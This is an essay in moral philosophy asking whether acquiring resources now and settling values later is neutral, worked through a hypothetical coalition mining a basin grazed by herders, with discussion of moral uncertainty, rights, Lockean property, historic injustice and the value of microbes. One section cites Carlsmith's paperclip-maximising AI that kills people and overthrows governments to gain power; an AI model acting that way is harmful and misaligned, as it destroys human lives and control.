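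Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, argues that the value at stake in the long-term future is astronomical on a wider range of views. If civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years with ten billion people per century, the expected number of future people is at least 10¹⁵. A moderate person-affecting view gives some value to creating happy people, though less than to helping those who already exist. If a new life counts for a thousandth as much as an existing one, 10¹⁵ new lives count for as much as 10¹² existing ones. A strict person-affecting view gives new lives no value, however many there are.

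Gottlieb also includes averagism, the view that the value of an outcome is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Future people may vastly outnumber everyone who has lived so far, so their quality of life would largely determine the average. Averagists therefore have a good reason to care about the future, but only a weak reason to want more resources, because they gain only if the resources make lives better. If the coalition uses a thousandfold increase to support a thousand times as many equally happy people, the average stays the same.

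More resources could also make the future worse. Gottlieb notes that several recent critics expect space settlement to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. In his framework, whether the future's expected value is positive or negative depends partly on the ratio of happiness to suffering and on how much weight each receives. People who agree that the stakes are enormous can therefore disagree about whether to pursue space settlement.

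### Easygoing and fussy views

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives some reason to think that it is common for moral views to place great value on large-scale resource acquisition. The objection that such acquisition is itself a value choice would be strong if only a few unusual views did so. The essay measures the value of a future on a scale where human extinction is 0 and a best feasible future, reached if things go exceptionally well, is 1. A future has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A view is "easygoing" if a wide range of futures score above one half, and "fussy" if very few do.

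The essay uses the term "easygoing liberalism" for the outlook of someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose, and who thinks that material abundance and individual freedom are nearly enough. Its example of a future that would satisfy such a person is "Common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond, free to do almost anything that harms no one, while nature on Earth recovers. This future needs only the resources of one solar system. Although someone with this outlook has much to gain from ending poverty, they would gain almost nothing from acquiring another galaxy.

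Moorhouse and MacAskill think easygoing views are hard to defend. They estimate that people could reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, and a society confined to the solar system would achieve far less.

A moral view that puts a ceiling on value can still be linear in practice. The most natural bounded view applies its ceiling to the whole universe, which probably contains an enormous number of other civilisations. If they already contribute a billion units, and value is R/(R + 1), where R is the universe's total, then the coalition's thousandth unit adds 99.9998% as much value as its first. The coalition's units cover such a short stretch of the curve that it is almost straight there.

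A view is easily satisfied only if it puts a fairly low ceiling on the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views can rank one option above another even when the second offers at least as good a chance of the universe reaching any given level of value. These views also combine good and bad in different ways, and the method can change whether growth is good. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, with one unit of each cancelling out at small scales. A joint method subtracts b from g and then applies the curve v, giving v(g − b). A separate method applies v to g and −b and adds the results, giving v(g) + v(−b).

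Suppose that 1% of what the coalition creates is bad, and use R/(R + 1) for goods and its mirror image for bads. As R rises from 1 to 1,000, joint value rises from 0.49 to 0.999. Separate value rises to 0.82 when R is about 10, then falls to 0.09 when R is 1,000, because the goods have almost reached their ceiling and adding more does little, while the bads have grown from 0.01 units to 10 and adding more still lowers the total. Someone who values goods and bads separately could therefore support the first mine and oppose the rest, even though every mine does 99 times as much good as harm.

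Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural, and point out that joint views have an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel out some quantity of bad, adding a Common-sense utopia around one star turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. But the separate method makes people fussy about harm. Under the essay's assumptions, one part in 10²² of bad is enough to spoil a future spread across all the reachable stars. People who use this method therefore have a reason to fear expansion unless they are almost certain it will go well.

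Ceilings also face another difficulty. Although extra money plausibly matters less to someone who is already rich, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* questions whether saving a third person's life counts for less because you have already saved two others. The main argument for a ceiling is that without one, a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh any certain benefit. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed Common-sense utopia.

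These arguments help defenders of the acquire-first strategy because they suggest that many plausible views place great value on scale. But they help less than they appear to, partly because value on a linear view also depends heavily on how people use resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far more valuable than typical ones, so a future full of free and happy people might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. The gain of 999 in the table assumes the best use. If the coalition's actual use is 1% as good by linear standards, the gain is about 10.

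The essay also considers only views that can compare any two prospects and assign them numbers. It leaves out views that treat some outcomes as incomparable and views that reject impartial goodness. Its classification may not include a villager who thinks she owes particular things to particular neighbours. It does discuss some environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which widespread space settlement could be a catastrophe no matter how people divide the stars.

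### Weighing the views against each other

Members of the coalition do not know which moral view is right, so they need a rule for acting under that uncertainty. Even if they all agree on how likely each view is to be right, the choice of rule can determine what they should do.

Take a member with 10% credence in a linear view, on which mining the basin gains 999, and 90% credence in a view centred on village life, on which it loses 10. A popular rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each view's score for an option by the probability that the view is right, then adding up the results. Compared with refusing, mining scores

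0.1 × 999 + 0.9 × (−10) = +90.9

so the member should mine. Now suppose that she first rescales each view so that the difference between its best and worst options is 1. Mining then gains 1 on the linear view and loses 1 on the village view, which gives

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

and she should refuse.

The argument for using the raw figures is that a good rule should account for the stakes. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares this to wearing a seatbelt, since a crash is unlikely but would matter far more than a moment's discomfort. Rescaling two options by their range removes the information about stakes. Mining would still score −0.8 if the linear gain were a trillion, because the score would depend only on the credences, 10% against 90%. Following the view one finds most likely gives the same answer.

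But sensitivity to stakes also allows an improbable view to take over the decision, a problem that philosophers call swamping. With the raw figures above, the linear view prevails whenever its probability exceeds about 1%. If R rises to a million and the village loss stays at 10, a probability of 0.001% is enough. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, established a general result of this kind. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value pushes people towards whatever the total view or critical-level views favour, even if they give those views low credence. (The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some set level.)

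A more basic problem with the raw figures is that neither view provides a common unit. If a theory only ranks options and gambles, multiplying all its scores by a positive number doesn't change those rankings. But multiplying only the village view's scores by 12 raises the loss to 120, so the total becomes 99.9 − 108 = −8.1 and the member should refuse. She gets +90.9 only if she has already decided how much village life is worth in the linear view's units.

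*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses total and average utilitarianism to illustrate how much the choice of how to compare stakes between theories matters. If we assume the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism settles almost every real decision about population, because our world has billions of people. If we instead assume they agree in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism settles almost all of those decisions.

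The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed scaling theories by range, which requires no common unit, and defended it as fair competition between theories. Andrew Sepielli replied that equalising the best and worst options is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise, say, the best option and the average. He also doubted that fairness applies, because a theory cannot be treated unfairly the way a person can. If a theory implies that little is at stake, an accurate summary should show that.

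Scaling by range within a single choice is also sensitive to options nobody would take. Suppose the coalition could poison the river. Poisoning it would serve neither goal, so it scores 0 on the linear view, the same as refusing, but −1,000 on the village view. The village view's range is now 1,000, which shrinks its loss from mining to 0.01. Mining then scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = +0.091, so the member should mine after all, even though she would never poison the river. Sepielli observed that this kind of instability can lead people to make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory they take seriously.

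One could instead use each theory's range over all possible options. That fails for a linear view with no upper limit, because its range is infinite. Using the range between extinction and the best feasible future gives a finite number, but it makes a view's influence depend on astronomy. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe people might affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this rule would then have cut the weight of an unbounded view by the same factor in choices whose effects had not changed, which they consider absurd.

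MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. They argue that this gives each theory "equal say", whereas scaling by range does not when a theory sorts nearly all options into right and wrong. In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory with very distant upper and lower limits. Scaling by range over all possible options forbids her to lie to a murderer to save her family, because lying counts as badly as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Equalising variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence. But it also requires a way to weight all possible options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no obvious principled way to do this. When applied to only the two options of mining and refusing, equalising variance gives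 the same verdict as scaling by range.

Moorhouse and MacAskill tested several rules for comparing moral views on a choice between a safe option, which very probably leads to Common-sense utopia, and a risky one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divided credence equally between an unbounded view, a view with limits in both directions, and a view with only an upper limit. Setting the gap in value between extinction and the best future to be the same for every view made the safe option far better. Equalising variance favoured it slightly. Comparing the views in pairs, using outcomes on which each pair seems to agree, strongly favoured the risky option.

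They tentatively conclude that unbounded views should carry more weight in choices between futures better than extinction. A footnote to their essay gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. Before learning anything about the world they were in, people with an unbounded view would want the most influence in worlds where they might create unlimited value, so they might agree to have very little influence in this one.

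The coalition can't avoid the dispute between its members by calculating an expected value, because its choice of rule already favours some of them. Scaling by range within a single choice is the hardest rule to defend, since including an option everyone rejects can reverse the result. But rejecting that rule doesn't show that +90.9 is correct, because the figure still depends on an exchange rate between happy lives and village life that neither view provides.

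### Gaining little and losing little

Defenders can reply that unequal gains alone are not an objection. If the coalition finds ore on an uninhabited island that matters to no one, mining it might gain 999 on the linear view and lose nothing on the village view. Every rule above then favours mining. People who already have enough have no complaint merely because someone else has a use for more. The reply applies equally to distant galaxies, as long as nobody minds what happens there.

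The reply fails when gains are small but losses are not. In the table, falling to a thousandth of today's resources reduces value by as much as a thousandfold increase raises it on both the logarithmic view (6.91) and the bounded view (0.499). On the linear view, the same fall reduces value by only 0.999, while the increase raises it by 999.

This matters because gathering resources on a large scale is often risky. Suppose that if the coalition fights its rival for the basin, it has a 10% chance of multiplying its resources by 1,000 and a 90% chance of keeping only a thousandth of them. The expected gain is about 99 on the linear view and −5.5 on the logarithmic one. Members with a linear view should want to fight, even though the most likely result is ruin for everyone.

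A small possible gain is also no evidence of a small possible loss when the loss comes from the acquisition itself. The village view lost 10 because a mining town would break up the community, regardless of how much steel was produced. If suffering has enough weight, the loss grows with every unit acquired, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is any limit to how bad a future can be.

The herders may lose their livelihood whichever view is right. Their loss enters these calculations only if some coalition member's moral view gives it weight.

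## The rights of people and other agents who are displaced

The herders who graze the basin in summer might answer that the coalition has no right to drive them out, however much the mine turns out to be worth. Someone who agrees with them rejects the claim that acquiring resources is permissible on every moral view.

### Limits that apply before anyone has decided

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described two ways a moral theory could take account of rights. The first is to make it a goal to minimize the total number of rights violations. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it because it would allow people to violate one person's rights whenever doing so prevented several violations by others. The second, which he adopted, is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, even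 the goal of reducing violations. He argued that using someone for other people's benefit ignores the fact that each person has only one life.

Suppose 40 families graze livestock in the basin, and the coalition could evict them and spend the proceeds of the mine on guards who would save 400 families elsewhere from eviction. If respect for rights is a goal to be promoted, the coalition should evict the 40 families, but if rights are side constraints, it is not permitted to do so, even to prevent more evictions.

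Side constraints, such as a right not to be evicted, cause particular trouble for a plan to act now and settle the moral questions later. After a mine has been dug, people can still decide whether to spend the money from the ore on clinics or festivals. But the families who lived there have already been evicted, and later reflection, however long, can only establish whether that was wrong.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), illustrates the problem with a person who can either save his drowning mother or ask a genie what the right decision is. The genie may well answer that he should have saved her, but by then she is dead. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, people who take over the world to find out whether they should have done so can still have done wrong, even if their new power gives them unlimited insight into the values they violated.

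Defenders can reply that side constraints restrict the means of acquisition, not the strategy itself. The coalition could buy ore from willing sellers or mine an uninhabited island, and Nozick had no objection to vast holdings built up without violating anyone's rights. This reply is correct, so the objection from rights applies only to some kinds of acquisition. But respecting the constraints also changes the strategy, because it leaves the coalition with fewer moves. The argument that a coalition can keep its share by copying its rivals relies on its being able to make any move they can.

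Many people who accept constraints also think they may be violated when enough is at stake. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avert a moral catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that such thresholds offer little protection when the possible gains are astronomical. Suppose someone thinks killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least a million. On Bostrom's estimate, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ people, so an act that raised the chance of settling it by just one part in 10³² would be worth a million lives in expectation. A believer in thresholds can avoid this result by counting only lives saved, not lives created, but that means siding with the person-affecting views on one of the questions the coalition hoped to leave for later.

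### People who like paperclips

Carlsmith's essay is about an imaginary AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, often uses as an example. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it takes everything apart, including people, to make more. Carlsmith thinks the usual diagnosis, that this AI has the wrong values, combines two separate worries. One is that such AIs would kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that they would gain enough power to shape the future according to their own values, so that nearly all of its resources went to things that people consider worthless.

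Existing moral and political traditions treat killing and theft very differently from wanting a different future. Killing and theft cross boundaries that people may defend by force. Someone may kill five intruders who break into their house to kill them, if there is no other way to survive, but may not run over five people in the road while rushing to hospital, even if that is also the only way to survive. Carlsmith argues that it is much less clear what these traditions permit people to do about someone who merely wants a different future.

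Carlsmith isolates the second worry by imagining a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips, which they stack in their gardens and garages. A liberal society has no grounds to object to them, just as it has none to object to stamp collectors or fans of noise music. Anyone angry about what they do with their own property has what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference, a preference about what others do within the share that is properly theirs. He observes that views that rank whole worlds by how good they are often involve such preferences, because a garden full of paperclips could have held something better.

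He then supposes that the sect works harder and coordinates better than everyone else, and comes to hold more power than all other groups combined. It breaks no laws, and everyone else ends up richer than they would have been without it. Its members still respect other people's rights, and others keep secure shares that are ample by today's standards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

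Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of loss from murder or robbery, partly because distant galaxies are not "in any meaningful sense" ours. Losing them to the sect would be like losing a race to settle uninhabited territory, whereas losing one's home to an invader is a violation. People may compete in the race, but they have much weaker grounds for violence against a rival settler than against an invader.

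Both sides of the dispute about neutrality can use this argument. It gives defenders of the acquire-first strategy a legitimate way to gather resources, since racing for what nobody holds crosses no boundary. But they cannot then call it self-defence when the coalition drives out a rival group that reached an empty valley first, because the rival took nothing from the coalition.

The thought experiment is easier than most real cases, however, because by stipulation every transaction is fair and everyone's share stays secure. Carlsmith admits that a real ethics of boundaries would need to answer hard questions about when something becomes a person's own, and about whether a society may tax rich lovers of paperclips to help the many poor people who prefer staples. The coalition faces such a question immediately, because the herders have used the basin for generations but have never claimed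 to own it.

### AI systems as neighbours

The question of whose boundaries count arises for AI systems too. Yudkowsky once proposed that the builders of an extremely powerful AI should have it do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, to the extent that their idealised wishes agreed. He wanted the builders to include everyone's wishes, not only their own, partly for reasons of fairness. Carlsmith asks why only humans should be included. If by then people share the world with many AI systems that matter morally and are at least as intelligent as humans, he thinks those systems should plausibly have a say too. Excluding them for not being human is prejudice, and excluding them because their values differ would also justify excluding many humans and, taken to its extreme, everyone except the builders.

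Carlsmith does not think this argument depends on settling whether AI systems are conscious. He is unusually open to tolerating and respecting cognitively sophisticated agents even if they are not conscious, because he doubts that present concepts of consciousness are sound enough to justify the moral importance people give them. He grants that he would then need another explanation of why people may own a laptop but not a slave. He thinks an AI system that makes paperclips with its own resources has a claim to be left alone, but one that wants to murder people or run a torture chamber does not.

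If Carlsmith is right, Christiano's picture of 99 human groups facing one AI needs a further premise, because it treats whatever the AI gains as lost to people. That assumption is natural if the AI is an aggressor, but less so if it is a peaceful neighbour with unusual tastes.

Wei Dai answered Carlsmith with a version of the acquire-first argument in the discussion below the essay. Dai argued that people's descendants might discover the correct moral theory after millions of years of moral philosophy, long after most of the universe had been given away. It would be safer to keep the resources and hand some over later if that proves to be right. Carlsmith agreed that this was important, but pointed out that the AI's builders could say the same about the rest of humanity, keeping all power while they worked out what they valued and sharing it afterwards if they concluded that they should.

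Dai replied that the two cases differ. Other people would not trust a small group to stay uncorrupted and then share, so the group's plan would provoke conflict. The group also has reason to distrust itself, since individuals and small groups who try to solve ethics alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck. He thought humanity as a whole was arguably the only group with a record of sustained philosophical progress. He also distinguished between taking away power that people already have and declining to give AI systems more power than they have.

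These are good reasons for a few people not to seize everything, but weaker reasons for humanity to keep everything, because AI systems that can reason about a human promise to share later may trust it no more than people would trust the builders. Dai's distinction between taking power and not giving it away is a stronger defence, but its result depends on who holds what at the start. In the basin, it protects the herders' present use and does not permit the coalition to end it.

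Treating AI systems as rights-holders is difficult because they can be copied. A commenter called tailcalled objected that someone could make enormous numbers of the simplest entity whose boundaries others must respect. If each copy had a claim to a share of resources, anyone could acquire more by making copies, and a coalition that honoured every claim would give control of the future to whoever copied fastest. Carlsmith's argument supports leaving existing AI systems in peace more strongly than it supports giving each new one an equal share.

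Carlsmith also concedes that his liberal ethic is not a "neutral arbiter". Drawing the line between paperclips and torture requires particular values, probably including specifically human ones. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible will think the paperclip sect's warehouses waste resources that could have supported more of them. The coalition acts against that person's values if it respects the herders' boundaries, and against the herders if it evicts them. Respecting rights may well be the better policy for people who are unsure about ethics, but defending it requires a moral argument because the policy is not neutral.

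### Taking what nobody owns

Since the herders have no title to the basin, the coalition might argue that it isn't taking anything from anyone. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic account of how people may come to own unowned things. Locke held that people own their labour and gain property in a thing by mixing their labour with it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others, a condition now known as the Lockean proviso. A person who drinks from a great river wrongs nobody, because there is still plenty of water for everyone else.

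Nozick doubted that mixing labour with land could settle how much a person acquires. If an astronaut clears a patch of ground on Mars, he asked, does the astronaut own the patch, the planet, or the whole uninhabited universe? He put more weight on Locke's proviso that enough and as good be left for others, but found that a strict reading of it rules out nearly all property. Suppose people take plots of land one after another until none is left for the last person, Z. Y, who took the last plot, left Z without enough. But then the person before Y left Y with no plot that Y could permissibly take, and so wronged Y, and the same argument applies to each earlier person, back to the first.

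Nozick therefore adopted a weaker version. Taking an unowned thing may deprive others of the chance to take it, but it must not leave them worse off overall than if the thing had remained open for everyone to use. He allowed an owner to make up the difference with other benefits, such as the jobs and goods that a system of private property produces. The condition still applies after the taking, so someone who owns one of many waterholes in a desert may not charge whatever they like if all the others dry up.

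Whether acquisition passes this test depends on the baseline one compares it with. Suppose that the herders' lives would score 10 if the basin stayed open to all, 12 if the coalition owned it and hired them, and 20 if they owned it and leased the ore to the coalition. The coalition's ownership then leaves them 2 points better off than open use would, but 8 points worse off than owning the basin themselves. G. A. Cohen argued in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick had no good reason to ignore the other ways people might have divided the resource. Cohen added that someone who works on another's land must follow the owner's orders, which is a loss even at higher pay. Nozick said that the question of the baseline needed more investigation than he had given it.

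The proviso is also hard to reconcile with the reason for acquiring resources first, which is to gain influence over the long-run future. A group that wants steel can leave others as much as they need, but a group that wants influence cares about its share, as the players in Taylor's games do. It can't take a larger share and leave "as good" for others. On Nozick's version, the coalition could try to compensate them with material comfort, as the paperclip sect does, but that assumes comfort makes up for having less say in what the future is like.

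### Better paid and worse off

Suppose each of the 40 families earns $2,500 a year from the summer grazing. At an interest rate of 5%, a right to that income is worth $50,000 per family, or $2 million for the whole basin. The coalition offers $3 million and tells the families they must leave. Each family receives $75,000, which yields $3,750 a year, 50% more than the grazing did.

The families have gained if being well off means having a good income, but they have lost if it means getting what one wants, since every family would rather have kept the pastures. On a third view, a good life for a herder consists partly in the practice itself, including the spring drive over the pass, the shared work, and teaching the children to read the weather. The families can buy houses in town with the money, but they can't buy back that life. A hedonist would judge by how they feel in ten years, and might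 find the parents miserable and the children delighted. Nobody can say whether the coalition has left the herders worse off without deciding which of these views is right, and the coalition is acquiring the basin because it has not yet decided that.

Asking the herders to put a price on the basin does not avoid the problem. The most they would pay to keep it depends on what they can afford, which might be $400,000 between them. The least they would accept to leave might be $10 million, or there might be no such sum. The coalition's $3 million is well above the first figure and well below the second. Using the first figure treats the basin as something the herders have to buy, while using the second treats it as already theirs. The test therefore can't show whether the coalition may take the basin until someone has decided whose it is.

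Attachment to a place may matter less than this example suggests. *Structural Injustice and the Place of Attachment* discusses the case of the Kunapa, an Aboriginal people in Australia, and argues that attachment helps to explain why people object to what others do with a place, but not why their objection is justified. On this account, a more promising question is whether the people suffer from structural injustice today. The herders would have a strong claim if they were poor and the law had long ignored them, and a weaker one if they were wealthy landowners who spent summers in the hills for pleasure. This test would let the coalition proceed in more cases. The proviso would still not be neutral, because it would rest on a theory of injustice instead of a theory of the good, and people disagree about both.

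### Whether space is empty

All these difficulties seem to disappear where there is nobody to displace. Norman Lewis made this point bluntly in *Space exploration is not the new colonialism*, a 2023 opinion piece responding to scientists who had warned that mining the Moon could perpetuate colonialism. Lewis argued that mining the Moon would exploit and colonise no one, because nobody lives there. He thought the critics were objecting to the rhetoric of colonialism, since there was no actual colonialism to object to.

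According to The Space Review's *For too long, colonial language has dominated space exploration*, the acting head of NASA told his staff that the United States had a "manifest destiny to the stars". In the nineteenth century, Americans used the idea of manifest destiny to justify driving Indigenous peoples off their land. But a bad slogan does not make harmless mining wrong, so critics need an objection to the mining itself.

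In *What's Wrong with Outer Space Colonialism?*, Alina Utrata argues that people can call a place empty only if they already think of it as territory, something they can divide into plots and own. The Moon is also a source of light, which astronomers, navigators and animals use and nobody owns. In 2022 a report from the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, proposed allocating plots of lunar land. The owner of such a plot would have a right to exclude others, and some authority would have to enforce that right.

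She takes her account of how this worked on Earth from the political theorist Robert Nichols. Many Indigenous communities did not think anyone could own land as territory, yet they say that colonists stole it. Nichols resolved the apparent contradiction by arguing that colonists turned the land into property in the act of taking it, so their idea of ownership was part of the taking. Locke's theory shows how this could happen. He called land that nobody had grazed, tilled or planted "waste", often using America as his example, so people who lived from the land in other ways could be treated as not using it at all.

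Utrata convincingly explains why "empty" is not a neutral description. The coalition might call the basin empty because it sees no fences there in winter. But the argument does not show that claiming the Moon would wrong people as colonists wronged those they evicted. Enforcing property rights takes coercion everywhere, even in a town where every owner bought fairly. People who enjoy moonlight would lose little or nothing to a small mine on the Moon, whereas the herders would lose their summer grazing to the coalition. Lewis is right that this is a large moral difference. Carlsmith also attaches great importance to the word "uninhabited", though he admits that the colonial comparison is hard to avoid.

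Lewis's defence is not neutral, however. He argues that some ways of understanding nature are more progressive than others because they bring material benefits, and that people should aim to be masters of the universe. Someone who regards the Moon as an ancestor, as members of some communities do, would have to give up that belief before finding the argument persuasive.

The reply that nobody lives there also overlooks some of those who could be displaced. Space programmes need launch sites on Earth, and Utrata points out that these can displace people who live nearby. Farther from Earth, no one knows which places are uninhabited. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the universe probably contains an enormous number of other civilisations, people who plan to claim every reachable galaxy cannot assume that they will never meet one.

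### Consent, payment and return

The coalition could avoid violating anyone's rights by asking the herders and accepting their answer. If they agree to sell, nobody else has to work out whether they are better off, because they have judged that for themselves. Getting their consent is the best way to make acquisition permissible on many different views. Christie notes in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals* that theories of just holdings must explain how land can rightly pass from one holder to another, and that they usually appeal to consensual exchange. But if the herders believe that nobody can sell the pastures, a signed contract may not mean to them what it means to the coalition.

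Individual consent can also fail to protect a community. Suppose it takes at least 20 families to drive the animals over the pass. If 25 of the 40 families sell willingly, the other 15 can no longer make the journey, and they lose their way of life even though they keep every right they had.

A formal sale may also be weak evidence of consent. In New Zealand, the British Crown bought 34 million acres of the South Island from Ngai Tahu, a Māori tribe, for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. A tribunal that the New Zealand government set up in 1975 to hear Māori grievances found that the Crown had acted unconscionably and had repeatedly broken its treaty with the Māori.

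The coalition might propose to take the basin now and compensate the herders afterwards. Nozick gave reasons against a general rule that would allow this. People would live in fear of what others might do to them, even if they knew that payment would follow. Compensation also gives the victim a worse deal than a sale would. Suppose the herders would willingly leave for $10 million, and the basin is worth $100 million to the coalition. In a voluntary sale, the herders could bargain for part of the $90 million difference. If the coalition takes the basin and pays full compensation, they receive $10 million and the coalition keeps the rest.

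The coalition could also promise to return the basin if it concludes, after reflection, that it should not have taken it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave a reason to doubt such promises in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), where he argued that a situation that was unjust when it arose can stop being unjust if circumstances change enough. His *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004) restates the argument with three scenarios set on a dry plain.

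1. Each group has its own waterhole, and each may fairly keep the others away. Then every waterhole in the east dries up except one. The group that holds it must now share, although it came by the waterhole justly.
2. Before the drought, a greedy group forces its way into another group's waterhole. That is unjust. Then the drought comes, and the intruders' own waterhole dries up. They are now entitled to share the one that they invaded.
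3. The intruders could have reached other water if they had stayed where they were, but after the invasion they are stranded. Their infant children would die on the journey west. The owners must share with them until they can move elsewhere, even though the injustice itself created the need.

Waldron developed the argument about New Zealand, where the population has grown about twentyfold since 1840 and most people, including Māori, now live in cities. He grew up in a family descended from settlers and says he is sure this is connected to his scepticism about claims based on who was there first.

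His third scenario most resembles the coalition's plan. If the coalition mines the basin, a town will grow around the mine. Several generations later, 20,000 people may live there who evicted nobody and have nowhere else to go. By the time the coalition concludes that the herders were right, it may be unjust to give the basin to the herders' descendants. Acquiring first can therefore rule out the remedy that was supposed to make it safe, and the longer the coalition reflects, the more time circumstances have to change.

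Waldron's 2004 paper concerns Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which were still expanding as he wrote, so he had to face the objection that his thesis rewards anyone who can sustain an injustice for long enough. He answered that if an act is unjust, people should not do it, and others should stop it or reverse it at once. The possibility that its results will one day be just is not "even the scintilla of a reason" to leave them in place. If anything, that possibility strengthens the case for acting quickly, because it adds to the victims' despair. But he refused to deny the thesis merely to deter wrongdoers. He compared withholding justice from the people who live in the town, in order to deter future invaders, to hanging an innocent man to prevent worse crimes. Like Nozick, he rejected committing one injustice to reduce the total.

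Critics have narrowed the thesis. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that unjust takings can become just distributions in limited circumstances, and that it is not clear that colonisation in Australia meets the conditions. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* argues that changed circumstances can cancel a claim to have a thing returned without cancelling a claim to have the wrong repaired. Waldron's account leaves room for this, since he treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question from whether the present situation is unjust. The herders' descendants might therefore have a claim to repair from the coalition even if they had no claim to the return of the basin.

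A coalition that meant to keep its promise to return the basin would have to keep the pastures fit for grazing and its own settlement small enough to leave. It would also have to help the herders keep their flocks and skills somewhere else in the meantime, because their great-grandchildren would have little use for the basin if they had never handled an animal. By taking these precautions, the coalition would give up much of what it hoped to gain from the basin.

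## Untouched nature and nonhuman interests

If nobody had ever grazed the basin, the coalition would not owe anyone payment or a promise to return it. But there would still be trout in the river, bacteria in the hot springs and a gorge of bare red rock below the pass. Some members think these are reasons to leave the basin alone even if no people live there.

### Calling a river a resource

A resource is something viewed as a means to somebody's ends. When the coalition lists the river as a resource, it records what the river can do for people, such as turning turbines and watering crops, and leaves out any value the river has apart from its uses. If the members then agree to gather as many resources as they can, they have in effect decided, without discussing it, that an undammed river is worth nothing in itself. The functions used earlier to compare moral views also leave out this kind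 of value, so when the coalition fells a forest, R rises and no other term falls.

In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1986) criticized the common view that Earth is a treasure and everything beyond it is empty waste, so that the only question about the Moon or Saturn is what people can make of it. He argued that people who ask what these worlds are good for never ask whether they are good. He thought people had belatedly learned to ask both questions about places on Earth, since they now value Antarctica, the Sahara and the deep sea, which offer little human comfort.

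Defenders of the acquire-first strategy can broaden the definition of "resource" to include a standing forest, because somebody may want it standing. That is a fair correction, but felling the forest then uses up one resource to produce another. The coalition can no longer settle whether to fell it by claiming that everyone wants more resources.

People who want to leave a place alone may be concerned about animals that can suffer, living things that cannot, or the place itself. These concerns can conflict. The standard objection, that nature has no interests, is much stronger against some of them than others.

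### Animals and microbes

Concern for sentient animals, those that can feel pain or pleasure, is the least disputed. First Things' *No to “Mars Rights,” Yes to Human Duties in Space* rejects the idea that dead planets have value in themselves or that microbes have a point of view people must consider. But it grants that explorers who found creatures on the level of dinosaurs or mammals would have serious duties not to damage them unduly while exploiting the planet. In the basin, such duties might require fish ladders, a smaller dam or a seasonal halt to blasting. These measures would make the mine more expensive but would not necessarily rule it out.

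Microbes are a harder case, and the one space agencies are most likely to face. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and the international Committee on Space Research maintains the detailed policy. According to *Space Research Ethics*, the committee judges missions mainly by their effect on research into life beyond Earth. That policy protects any Martian microbes as future specimens. In 2006 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended an international workshop on whether to protect Mars itself as well as research there.

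In *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life* (2011), the ethicist Richard Randolph and the NASA scientist Christopher McKay proposed an ethic for that purpose. They attribute intrinsic value, meaning value apart from any usefulness, to every living organism but not to anything lifeless. For microbes, they draw on Charles Cockell, who argues that even unconscious organisms have something like interests. Microbes reproduce, grow in preferred directions, and swim towards nutrients and away from harmful chemicals. Cockell concludes that people owe them "biorespect", though he accepts that nobody can avoid killing microbes in practice.

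Randolph and McKay likewise allow people to kill other organisms, within limits. They add that much of this killing is necessary on Earth for human survival and flourishing, whereas all of it would be discretionary on Mars, because nobody has to go there. If explorers found a living ecosystem in a Martian cave, they would first have to observe it without contact and learn what the organisms need. They could then take samples, in proportion to their purpose and without endangering the species or the ecosystem.

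Cockell's argument has a problem, because a thermostat also responds to its surroundings and nobody owes it respect. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* (2025) grants that all organisms have interests and natural purposes, but denies that this alone gives people any reason to care about microbes. It adds that people cannot reasonably treat the survival of a dangerous pathogen as a moral obligation. The pathogen example is weak support for this denial, since a person may shoot a charging bear and still think that bears matter. The thermostat problem remains, however, and although Randolph and McKay appeal to the fact that microbes and humans are both alive, this will persuade only people who already think that being alive is what counts.

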